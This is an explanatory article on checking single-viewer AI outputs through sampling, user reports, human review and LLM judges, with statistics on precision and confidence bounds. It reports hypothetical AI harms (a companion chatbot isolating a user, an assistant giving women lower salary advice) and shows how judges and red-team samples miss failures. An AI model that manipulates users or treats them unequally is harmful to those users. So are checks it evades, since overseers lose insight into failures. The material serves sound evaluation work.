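# Checking AI outputs that only one user sees: sampling, user reports, human review and automated checkers

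## Why one check can cover shared content but not an output only one user sees

Content checking means finding items that break a written standard, such as a post that incites violence or an article with an invented quotation, so that someone can remove, correct or count them. Its usual methods were developed for shared outputs, which many people see in the same form, such as a video, a news article or a fixed level in a computer game. AI systems now also produce many single-viewer outputs, which a system generates for one user and normally nobody else sees, such as a chatbot's answer, a picture made to one customer's description, or a line that a game character improvises for one player.

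Whether an output is shared depends on how many people see it. An AI-written article on a news site is shared, and a chatbot's answer becomes shared if the user posts it and other people read it. Personalisation alone does not mean that only one user sees an item. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, observed that there may be as many versions of Facebook's newsfeed as there are users, and thought the same might become true of ChatGPT. But a personal newsfeed is largely an arrangement of posts that other people also see, so a check on one post covers every feed that carries it, whereas a chatbot usually writes each answer afresh.

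One review of a popular video covers everyone who watches it afterwards, but a review of an output that only one user sees can't be shared this way. The company that runs an AI system may want to know how often it fails, meaning how often its outputs break the standard, while a user wants to know whether the answer on their screen is sound. The company can know the failure rate quite well without being able to tell any given user whether their answer was one of the failures.

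### Valve's rules for game content

Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, makes a version of this distinction in its rules. It previously refused games made with AI. In January 2024, GeekWire reported, it began accepting most of them if developers disclosed what the AI does. Valve's *Content Survey*, which developers complete before release, separates two kinds of AI content. Pre-generated content is anything developers create with AI tools during development, such as art, code or sound. Live-generated content is anything AI tools create while the game is running.

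Valve's reviewers evaluate pre-generated content in the same way as the rest of the game. It is already in the build (the version of the game that the developer submits), so before any customer sees it, they can check that it is not illegal or infringing and that it matches the game's marketing, as the developer promised. Live-generated content does not exist at the time of the review. Valve applies the same rules to it and also requires developers to describe their guardrails, the measures meant to keep the AI from generating illegal content. GeekWire gives the example of a character that reacts to each player in real time instead of choosing among reactions that a writer prepared. A reviewer could talk to that character for an hour and find nothing wrong, but customers would have different conversations with it.

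Much of the burden therefore shifts to the developer and to the period after release. The form Valve introduced in January 2026 makes developers responsible for guardrails that protect users from inappropriate and illegal content, and Valve will pull a game if its guardrails fail, according to PCGamesN's *Valve's new Steam AI disclosure cares about what you actually see*. Players can report illegal live-generated content through a button in the Steam overlay, a menu that opens over a running game, as PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* noted. Valve refuses to ship adults-only sexual content that an AI generates live, rather than relying on guardrails and reports, because, it says, such content could impair its ability to enforce legal limits and meet customers' expectations.

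Review before release is slow, but one approval covers every copy sold. In November 2026, Valve told developers that it aims to test each build within three to five days but was taking up to 12 business days, largely because so many builds needed a second review, according to VGC's *Steam says it's 'running behind' when reviewing pre-release games* (2026). Reviewers also check that the developer has properly disclosed the use of AI, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports a community analysis of 63,600 Steam releases, which found disclosures on 49.9% of the games released in October 2026, up from 1.7% when Valve introduced the rule. That count covers AI content in general, so it doesn't show how many games generate content live.

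Games generated material during play long before language models existed. *Rogue* (1980) built a new dungeon for every session, so most of its levels had only one viewer. *Elite* (1984) computed its galaxies from fixed starting numbers, so all players shared the same ones even though no artist had designed them. This technique, called procedural generation, is easier to check than a language model because developers write the rules and often the parts too. They can test that every room has an exit, and in many games they can rebuild a faulty level from its seed, the number that started the generator. A language model that speaks for a character can produce sentences that no developer wrote or thought of, including insults, false statements about real people and dangerous advice.

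### How platforms check shared content

Social media companies handle far more items than Valve does, and few posts get a human review before publication. Software does the first checks. YouTube scans videos and comments as soon as a user tries to publish them. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, too many for thousands of reviewers. Meta reported in *How technology detects violations* (October 2023) that, for most categories, its software found more than 90% of offending content before any user reported it. That figure covers only content Meta acted on, so it leaves out violations that nobody found. Meta has since begun phasing in more advanced AI systems, which take over enforcement where they have consistently outperformed existing methods in tests. Under the plan in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), users can still report content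 and appeal, and people still make the most consequential decisions.

Social media companies prioritise human review partly by how widely content is seen or shared. Meta orders its review queue by the severity of the possible harm, how fast people are sharing the item and how likely it is to break the rules. TikTok has said that its automated systems may send a video with many views to moderators for further review. These audience signals can't help prioritise outputs that each have only one viewer. In Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team notes that a misinformation classifier on a social network could rely almost entirely on the speed and pattern of resharing rather than on what a post said. A conversation between one user and one AI has no resharing, so companies depend much more on the content itself, although they can still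 look for suspicious behaviour across accounts.

User reports add the judgement of people who have seen the item. Any logged-in user can flag a video on YouTube, and reviewers then evaluate it against all of the site's guidelines, whatever reason the user gave. YouTube received more than 30 million such flags in the last three months of 2017. On some platforms, however, reports lead to only a small part of enforcement. In a California filing for the second half of 2025, TikTok attributed the vast majority of its action to its own automated and human moderation.

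The person who complains is often not the person at risk. *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, by Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues, examines this in advertising, where regulators have long depended on complaints, mostly from third parties with relevant knowledge or concern. For example, a financial adviser might report an advertisement for a fraudulent tax service, or a teacher might report one that plays on teenagers' worries about their bodies. Once advertisers target individuals, the adviser and the teacher may never see these advertisements. The paper calls this loss of a shared context epistemic fragmentation. Its evidence concerns advertising, but the problem is arguably worse with chatbots. A targeted advertisement usually still reaches a group, while a chatbot's wrong answer about tax may be seen only by the user, who asked because they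 did not know the right one.

Platforms also match new items against old ones. When reviewers have found that a video breaks the rules, YouTube can store a hash of it, a short digital fingerprint, and use it to block further uploads of the same file. Meta (2022) described software that can detect the same content millions of times, so that one judgement removes a very large number of copies. Items that are almost the same are harder to handle. In Meta's example, a screenshot of a misleading health post with a menu bar along the top is still misleading, while a nearly identical image with two words changed is accurate. If the software matches too loosely, it removes accurate posts, possibly by the million, and if it matches too strictly, it misses the screenshot. This problem arises only in marginal cases for shared content, but it is normal for chatbot answers, because a chatbot that answers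 the same question for a thousand people may word the answer in hundreds of ways, some of them correct and some not.

The remaining method estimates how common violations are across all views, but doesn't itself remove any content. Meta's *Prevalence* defines prevalence as the estimated percentage of all views that were views of violating content. Meta samples views, has people label the content in them, and calculates the percentage that showed violations. If 20 of every 10,000 views showed a violation, prevalence would be 0.20%. Meta counts views because users might see a violating post a million times or never. Google's *Transparency Report* gives a similar measure for YouTube, the Violative View Rate, which is estimated from a sample of video views and excludes spam. YouTube cautions that its margins of error don't account for the quality of reviewers' decisions.

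At the image-sharing site Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, write the quantity as

θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

where Cⱼ is the number of views that item j received in a day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. Suppose that a site has 1,000 posts and a million views, and that ten of the posts are bad. Nobody opens nine of them, and the tenth gets 50,000 views. Then 1% of the posts are bad but prevalence is 5%. The Pinterest team found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. It gives several reasons why reports alone are an incomplete guide, among them that some users do not report content they were looking for.

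### What changes when there is one viewer

Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to judge an item. For a post with a million views, that works out to 60 microseconds of review per view, compared with a full minute for an output that only one user sees. Reviewing a million single-viewer outputs would take one person about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work, and would cover no more views than the one minute spent on the post.

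User reports are also less likely to catch a bad item when fewer people see it. If each viewer reports the item with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n viewers reports it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses a p of one in 1,000 only for illustration, since real rates depend on what users notice and whether they bother to report it.

| Viewers of the item | Review cost per view | Chance of at least one report |
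|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 seconds | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 60 milliseconds | 63% |
| 10,000 | 6 milliseconds | 99.995% |
| 1,000,000 | 60 microseconds | practically 100% |

If one viewer in 1,000 reports a problem, a platform can expect about ten reports of a bad item with 10,000 viewers, and it could miss most of them and still learn of the problem. If a system instead generates 10,000 separate bad outputs for 10,000 people, the company can again expect about ten reports, but each concerns a different output, so about 9,990 failures go unreported.

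Reports on shared content also arrive in time to protect later viewers. At one report per 1,000 viewers, the first comes after about 1,000 views on average. If a video would otherwise reach a million people, removing it promptly after that report spares nearly all of them. YouTube said in 2021 that it removed 75% of violating videos before they had ten views, according to TechRadar's *YouTube releases data on removal of rules-breaking videos*. Even a removal that fast would be too late for an output that is viewed only once. Any harm happens at that first view, so a check can protect the viewer only if it finishes before the output appears. Automated checks often don't finish in time. Forum AI observes that most teams show the response while the check is still running, betting that most responses are fine.

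A reviewer's verdict on an output that only one user sees applies only to that output. The reviewer may find an invented quotation in one answer, but another user's answer to the same question may contain a different invention or none, and somebody has to read it to find out. If the reviewer works out why the model invented the quotation, engineers may be able to change the model and prevent similar failures, but the answers that other users have already received remain unchecked.

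A chatbot's answer also normally has no public copy. It may survive only in the company's logs and the user's history, if either keeps it. By contrast, a journalist can look up a suspicious public post, a rival expert can dispute it in a reply, and a researcher can collect thousands like it. Taking down the chatbot's answer would achieve little, because the user has already read it and perhaps acted on it.

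### What a random sample can still measure

Sampling still works for outputs that only one user sees, because it doesn't depend on an item having many viewers. Setting every Cⱼ to 1 in the Pinterest formula removes the weights, and θ becomes the failure rate, which is the number of bad outputs divided by the number of all outputs. Sampling views is then the same as sampling items.

If a service produces ten million answers in a day and reviewers find 20 failures in a random sample of 1,000, they would estimate a failure rate of 2%, or about 200,000 bad answers that day. The margin of error depends mainly on the size of the sample. At a minute per answer, the review takes under 17 hours. But it doesn't identify the bad answers among the 9,999,000 that the reviewers didn't read.

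The sample has to come from all the outputs, so somebody must have access to them, which can be an obstacle. Meta excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct from its prevalence figures, and these are the part of its services most like conversations with a chatbot.

### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

To judge each output, a company needs a checker, an automated system that labels every output as failing or passing. Checkers pass some outputs that should fail and fail some that should pass. The counts below are for an imaginary checker that has labelled 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are real failures.

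| | Real failures | Sound outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Checker passes | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The failure rate is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the checker flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The other ten are misses. Specificity is the share of sound outputs that the checker passes, here 9,702 out of 9,900, or 98%. The other 198 are false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are real failures, here 90 out of 288, or about 31%.

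When sound outputs outnumber failures by 99 to one, a checker with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity is wrong in more than two thirds of its flags, because a small error rate among the sound outputs yields more flags than the failures do. Precision falls further as failures become rarer. If only ten of the 10,000 outputs were failures, the same checker would flag nine of them along with about 200 sound outputs, for a precision of about 4%. Dobi and colleagues give a starker example from their own field. Where one item in 1,000 breaks the policy, a checker that wrongly flags just one sound item in 1,000 will be wrong in about half of its flags.

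The checker in the table also flags 2.88% of outputs when the failure rate is 1%, so its raw count of flags would be a poor estimate of how often the system fails. It is more useful for protecting individual users, because only ten in 9,712 of the outputs it passes are failures, or about one in 970, compared with one in 100 without the checker.

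## Defining a failure and the evidence needed to see it

The counts in the table above depend on someone having already decided which of the 10,000 outputs are failures. An aim such as "answers should be accurate" is too vague to decide this, because two reviewers who share it can still disagree about an answer that turns 46% into "about half". They need a pass or fail rule, written before they start, that specifies what to look up and how to treat borderline cases.

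For a research assistant, part of "accurate" could become the rule that an answer fails if any words in quotation marks do not appear in the source it cites, ignoring differences in punctuation. For a recipe assistant, part of "appropriate" could become the rule that a recipe fails if it contains an ingredient the user has said they are allergic to. Each rule covers only a small part of the original aim, so a company needs several, and its failure rate means little without the list of rules. Each rule also determines what evidence a reviewer needs, such as the cited source for the quotation rule and the user's stated allergies for the recipe rule.

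Whether an output breaks a safety rule often depends on its severity as well as its topic. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy with two steps. A reviewer first assigns a category and a severity, then checks whether the policy lists that combination as unsafe. A remark that women have suffered discrimination in the past falls under "violence and hate", but it passes because it is neutral information and therefore has low severity. A company that wants a stricter standard can add to the list of unsafe combinations without changing the categories.

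A written rule helps only if the checker applies it. Many checkers are judges, which are language models that grade outputs according to written instructions. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges altered policies, including one that counted even a neutral mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe. On a set of 779 items in four languages, the altered policies required new verdicts on more than 15% of the items, but the judges changed their verdicts on only about 5% on average. Their accuracy under the original policy barely changed when they were given no policy at all. They followed the altered definitions much better when the researchers called the two classes "1" and "2" and did not mention safety, which suggests that the judges could understand the new rules but tended to fall back on the idea of safety they had learned in training. A company with an unusual rule should test its judge on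 items where that rule and common practice disagree, because overall agreement with human labels can be high even if the judge ignores the rule.

### Five kinds of evidence

| Failure | Example | Evidence that reveals it | Can a check on one output detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive wording | A reply contains a slur | The reply | Yes |
| Conflict with a source | A summary contains an invented quotation | The summary and the article | Only with the article attached |
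| Conflict with facts about the user | A brownie recipe with walnuts, for a user with a nut allergy | The recipe and the allergy | Only with the allergy attached |
| Harm that builds up over a long history | A companion chatbot gradually draws a user away from friends, though each reply is harmless by itself | Months of conversation | No, because no single reply breaks the rule |
| Unequal treatment | An assistant suggests lower salary demands to women than to equally qualified men | Answers to many comparable users | No, whatever else is attached |

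Unequal treatment is the clearest case of a failure that checking single outputs cannot detect. If an assistant advises one user to ask for a salary of $60,000 and another with the same experience to ask for $66,000, the failure is the difference between the two. The $60,000 advice may be reasonable on its own, so a reviewer who reads only that conversation will not find the failure.

Gradual harm also escapes a check on single replies, but a reviewer can find it by checking the whole history. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* describes overreliance, social manipulation and inappropriate attachment to a chatbot as harms that develop through repeated interaction. Other failures occur late in a conversation but in a particular reply. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark (a standard test set) that scores replies against written design requirements, includes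 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which the first violation came after a clean opening exchange. A check on opening replies would have passed all 229. A check on every reply could in principle find the violations, although the judge may need the earlier messages to recognise them.

### Judges without the source

Invented or contradicted facts can be hard to see in an answer because the answer may read well. In one case from RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers with errors marked by people, a user asked what it typically costs to add a second storey to a home. The assistant looked up three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to give a figure, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that received only the answer found nothing wrong in three runs, but it flagged the error when it also received the passages.

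Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much this missing material matters. They tested three judges on seven public benchmarks, varying only what they showed the judge. The clearest figures come from 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Without the document, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing scores 0.5) was between 0.565 and 0.587. With the document, it was between 0.775 and 0.795. Although the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, the judges' scores without the document differed by at most 0.022.

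A judge without the source may catch most errors by flagging nearly everything. On news summaries, a judge without the article flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences and caught slightly fewer errors. A company that measured only how many errors its judge caught would have preferred the version without the article.

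The added material also has to be the right material. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the source for a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per sound answer. Adding a correct, human-written summary beside the news article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, probably because two good summaries of an article can include different facts, and the judge treated facts missing from the human-written summary as errors. Having a correct answer for comparison did help on questions with only one right answer. Comparing each new chatbot answer with an approved one, as a substitute for the matching that platforms use on shared content, will therefore produce many false alarms wherever good answers can differ.

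Seeing the source did not always help the judge. It raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, and it made the judge worse at finding errors in two sets of translations from English.

### When a system acts on a poorly informed judge

Some systems automatically revise an answer when a judge flags a fault, so a false alarm can damage a sound answer. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions with 1,664 requirements that a program could check, such as length limits. The program scored the revisions, so the judge could not affect the result by favoring revisions that followed its own feedback.

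| Feedback before one revision | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| None, no revision | 84% |
| Complaints from a judge shown only the response | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no complaints | 87% |
| Complaints from a judge also shown the instructions | 88% |
| A correct list of the unmet requirements | 90% |

When the system revised its responses using complaints from the judge that saw only the response, it fixed 90 unmet requirements and broke 331 that it had met. When told only to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The damage also accumulated over three rounds in a test on 300 of the responses, with the share of requirements met falling from 85% to 68%.

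That judge lacked even the user's request, which a deployed judge would normally receive. In a more realistic follow-up, the judge received the request without its requirements on format, length and wording, as if an operator had put them in separate instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by eight points. On question answering, where the judge had the question and lacked only the background material, accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. An instruction to revise alone lowered it to 74%, so most of that loss may come from asking the system to revise. On arithmetic problems, the loss was within the margin of error.

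A judge may not need the whole source to find errors in an answer. In a test on 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues kept only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, though false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per sound answer. When the researchers removed those sentences and kept the rest, false alarms nearly tripled. These results suggest that a judge can find most of the same errors with a short, well-chosen excerpt, but they come from a single run with one judge on one dataset, so the exact share may differ elsewhere.

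### Facts about the user

Advice that is safe for most people can be dangerous for the person who asked. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from three chatbots and had a judge rate its safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular user whose profile had been written by healthcare and finance professionals. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with low incomes, heavy debts and chronic illness, the same answers fell from about 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge saw the profile. Nobody compared the judge's scores with those of human experts, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

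The result also complicates the rule against unequal treatment. A chatbot that gives everyone the same debt advice treats users equally in one sense but exposes some to much more risk than others. The rule has to specify whether users must get the same answer or equally safe answers. For a personalised system, it also has to specify which differences between users may affect the output.

Users could mention their circumstances when they ask. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding up to five facts to each question, based on what users thought they would disclose or what professionals considered relevant. The score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but ratings with and without the full profile still differed by about one point.

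Sometimes an assistant loses a relevant fact that the user has disclosed. In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 conversations in which a user mentioned facts such as a drug allergy in passing and later asked a question that depended on them. With its full memory, the assistant recalled the facts 97% of the time. When that memory was compressed to 20% of its size, as might be necessary on a phone, it recalled them 0% to 1% of the time. In 99% of these failures, the assistant asked the user for the information again, which is much safer than guessing. But a checker that reads only the compressed memory would have no record of the allergy either, and could approve a harmful recommendation.

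A memory system can also store a fact but fail to retrieve it when it is needed. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) gives the example of a user who mentioned a severe nut allergy in one session and a love of baking in another. The system stored the two facts without linking them, so a search prompted by a recipe request could return the love of baking but not the allergy. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes a related error, in which an assistant concludes that there is no allergy risk because nobody has complained of one. A checker that treats an empty allergy field as proof of no allergy would make the same error.

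### When the standard is the user's own judgement

Giving a judge the evidence works best when a rule determines what follows from it. Personalised systems also aim to give people what they want, and a judge with all the documents may still get that wrong. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied MyScholarQA, a system that infers a researcher's interests from papers they choose, proposes ways to tailor a report, and writes it. The system did well in tests with synthetic users and automated scoring. The team then held 90-minute interviews with 21 real users, all computer science researchers, who brought their own papers and questions.

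The users were satisfied with 73% of what they rated. Their complaints about the rest revealed nine common kinds of error that the earlier tests had missed. For example, some profiles overstated a user's expertise, and some proposed changes would have made a report too narrow. To find out whether better automated tests could have caught these errors, the researchers asked four judges to predict whether a user had liked or disliked an item. The judges received the same context as the users, including the papers and proposed changes, along with a definition of the quality being judged and six labelled examples.

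For each item that a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked. Always answering "liked" would therefore be right about two thirds of the time, and none of the four judges beat this majority-class baseline. Removing the examples or the definitions made little difference. The study covers one system and one profession, and Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a judge trained on many more users' ratings might do better. Still, this problem differs from that of a judge that lacks an article and can improve when it receives it, because these judges already had the users' material and could not predict the users' reactions.

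### Harms in a user's history, and simulated users

In the position paper *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Require User-Centered Auditing* (2026), Hannah Cha argues that some harms emerge only in an ongoing interaction, because a personalised system changes as it learns about a user and the user interprets each reply in light of earlier ones. Cha argues that common audits miss these harms because they assume that auditors can specify harms outside real use, that members of a group agree about what harms them, and that harms stay the same over time. For example, a fitness assistant might send daily calorie reminders that one user finds useful. Another user, who is recovering from an eating disorder, might welcome them at first but find them harmful after a month. A list of failures written beforehand might not include those later reminders.

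One reply is that the system could learn what each user considers harmful. Cha objects that this would require more work and disclosure from marginalised users in particular, and instead proposes ways for users and communities to describe harms as they arise.

Another option is to simulate the history, usually by having a language model play the user. Invented histories have several advantages. Zhu and colleagues knew exactly which facts the assistant needed because they had planted them, and they used no real person's health data. Researchers can also run the same history twice and change only the user's name or sex, which tests for unequal treatment more cleanly than comparing real users who differ in many ways. And they can study dangerous systems without exposing anyone to them. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tested assistants that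 its researchers had deliberately made harmful, and found that outcomes worsened as conversations continued.

These advantages count against the strongest version of Cha's argument, that only a real person's history can reveal a harm that depends on history. An invented history is enough when a written rule and a set of planted facts determine whether an output fails, as in the allergy case.

The calorie reminders are different because their harm depends on how a person reacts, and simulated users are poor evidence of that. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants on tasks in which a user asks an AI agent for help. The simulated users were too cooperative, rarely showed realistic frustration, and gave more positive feedback than people did, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with real users. *Lost in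 Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users exposed different failures from those real users encountered, and they were the least reliable stand-ins for speakers of African American English and Indian English. A simulated audit may therefore be weakest for some of the people Cha is most concerned about. Both comparisons used short tasks, so they don't measure how well a simulator would reproduce months of conversation.

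### The checker needs the user's data

CDT's *How Advanced AI Systems are Personalized* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, defines personalisation as changing a system according to information about individual users or groups. A checker often needs the same information to judge whether the change was right. If a company removes health details from conversations before anyone reviews them, it protects users' privacy but also removes the only evidence that a recipe an AI suggested was dangerous for a particular user.

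Giving the checker the details creates another place they can leak from. FPF's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, an analysis from a privacy think tank, warns that people disclose intimate facts to chatbots, that those facts may accidentally reach third parties, and that deleting them may not fully work. To keep facts such as allergies from being lost, Zhu and colleagues recommend storing safety-critical facts separately in an auditable store. This has the same drawback, because the store is a readable list of the user's most sensitive information.

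A checker could receive only the few facts that bear on the output, such as the nut allergy for a recipe, instead of the user's full history. The finding that 11% of a source accounted for most of the effect suggests this could work, but that finding concerned retrieved passages and hasn't been tested on personal histories. The timing of the selection would also matter. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the two best compression methods allowed 83% and 87% recall of the planted facts when they could use the user's later question to decide what to keep, but 1% or less when they couldn't. A company would therefore need to keep the full history, at least on the user's own device, until the output exists and software can select the facts relevant to it.

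A company can't detect unequal treatment from a few facts selected from one person's history. To learn whether an assistant gives worse advice to one ethnic group, the company has to know or infer the ethnicity of many users, including those who never mentioned it. Tests with invented users don't require this information, but they only show how the assistant responds to differences the testers thought to include, which may not be the ones that affect real users.

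## Sampling outputs to estimate how often failures occur

Once a company has written its rules and can give reviewers the evidence they need, it can estimate its failure rate by having them apply the rules to a random sample of outputs. The earlier estimate of 2%, from 20 failures among 1,000 answers, has a margin of error of a little under one percentage point. Serious failures are often much rarer, and reviewers may find none. The estimate and the margin of error from the usual formula are then both zero, which wrongly implies that the company can be certain its system never fails. The counting service in *SignalCount* (2026), which estimates how many records in a collection match a description, avoids this mistake by reporting an upper limit above zero whenever its sample contains no match.

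### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose that a fraction p of all outputs are failures. One random output is sound with probability 1 − p, so n random outputs are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, a sample of 1,000 would come up clean only about once in 23,000 tries, so a company with a clean sample of that size can dismiss a rate of 1%. It can't dismiss a rate of 0.1%, which would produce a clean sample 37% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have exactly a 5% chance:

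(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of outputs sampled. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 outputs with no failures, the bound is 0.3%. The 3 depends on the confidence level. *SignalCount* uses 90%, which gives 2.3, and a company that wanted 99% would use 4.6. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one in 20 samples of that size would contain no failures.

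A company can also choose a failure rate to rule out and calculate how many outputs it must check without finding a failure. The sample sizes below come from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The last column shows how many failures a service with 100 million outputs a day would still produce at each rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed | Review time at one minute each | Failures a day at that rate |
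|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 hours | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 5,000 hours | 1,000 |

One reviewer would need about two and a half years of full-time work to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000, and the service could still produce nearly 1,000 failures every day.

The 300,000 figure also assumes that the sample contains no failures. With one failure among n outputs, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 474,000 outputs to rule out the same rate. Even if the true rate were one in a million, a tenth of the rate the company was trying to rule out, a sample of 300,000 would still contain at least one failure about 26% of the time.

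Measuring the rate of a rare failure takes far more outputs than ruling out a higher rate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in 1,000,000 requires about ten million outputs. Comparing two versions of a system also takes many outputs. Kaur calculates that a company needs about 3,700 outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, whereas 299 outputs without a failure are enough to rule out a rate of 1% for one version.

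Published safety tests are often too small to support the claims based on them. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them safely, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on such prompts would get a perfect score 59% of the time. Kaur recommends that companies publish the bound instead of reporting only that they observed no harmful outputs.

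### When the rule of three gives false assurance

The calculation assumes that each sampled output adds independent information. Reviewers may want to read whole conversations because they often need the earlier messages, but replies from the same conversation tend to pass or fail together. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten replies per conversation and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300,000 replies carry about as much information as 158,000 independent ones. A company can avoid this loss by drawing single replies at random from the whole log.

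The same problem arises when testers generate several answers to one prompt. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts led to a harmful response from its Claude 2 model. But the testers had generated five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that the published figures don't show how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users would care about the rate per response, because responses are what they receive.

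A sample also has to come from the outputs the company wants to know about. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots. Prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. A clean result on test prompts doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use unless there is some reason to think the two are related. Kaur's comparison covers only ordinary questions, so the test prompts may still resemble what attackers send.

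The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they miss half, the true bound is twice as high, so a company needs to correct for its reviewers' or checker's errors.

### Separate assurance for each group of users

An overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group of outputs. If 2% of a service's outputs are in Welsh, a random sample of 300,000 will contain about 6,000 Welsh ones. If reviewers find no failures in the whole sample, the company can rule out an overall failure rate above 1 in 100,000, but for Welsh it can only rule out a rate above 1 in 2,000.

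To give each of 50 groups the same assurance as the service as a whole, reviewers would need 300,000 clean outputs from each group, or 15 million in total. At one minute per output, the review would take 250,000 hours, or about 120 years of full-time work for one person. Some groups may still pass by luck. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100,000 in all 50 groups, two or three of them would, on average, produce a clean sample. Keeping the chance of even one such mistake below 5% would take about 690,000 outputs per group, or nearly 35 million in total.

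Pinterest's system for measuring policy violations uses one daily sample for many breakdowns, such as by country or by age of content. Dobi and colleagues did this by storing, for each sampled item, how many of its views came from each segment. A chatbot company could similarly store the language and topic of each sampled answer. It then wouldn't need to draw a new sample for every question, but the number of Welsh answers in the sample of 6,000 would stay the same.

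### Reading more of the outputs that are likely to fail

Reviewers can learn more from the same number of outputs if they concentrate on the kinds that fail most often. In stratified sampling, the company divides its outputs into groups, samples each group separately, and weights the results by group size.

Suppose a research assistant produces a million answers, 100,000 of which contain quotations, and reviewers have time to read 2,000. A simple random sample would include only about 200 answers with quotations, so the reviewers instead read 1,000 with quotations and 1,000 without. They find 40 failures in the first group and two in the second, which are failure rates of 4% and 0.2%. Applied to all the answers in each group, these rates give an estimated 4,000 and 1,800 failures, or 0.58% of the million answers. The raw share of failures in the sample, 42 out of 2,000, is 2.1%. Compared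 with a simple random sample, stratifying makes the overall estimate slightly more precise in this case and the estimate for answers with quotations more than twice as precise.

Importance sampling extends this idea by using software to score every output for risk and making outputs with higher scores more likely to enter the sample. Each sampled failure then counts as one divided by its chance of selection, which corrects for the oversampling of high-risk outputs. In the example below, the software uses only two scores, giving high-risk outputs a 1 in 10 chance of selection and all others a 1 in 990 chance.

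| | Outputs that day | Outputs read | Failures found | Each failure counts as | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| All others | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 990 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. A simple random sample of 2,000 would have contained about two failures, which is too few for a useful estimate.

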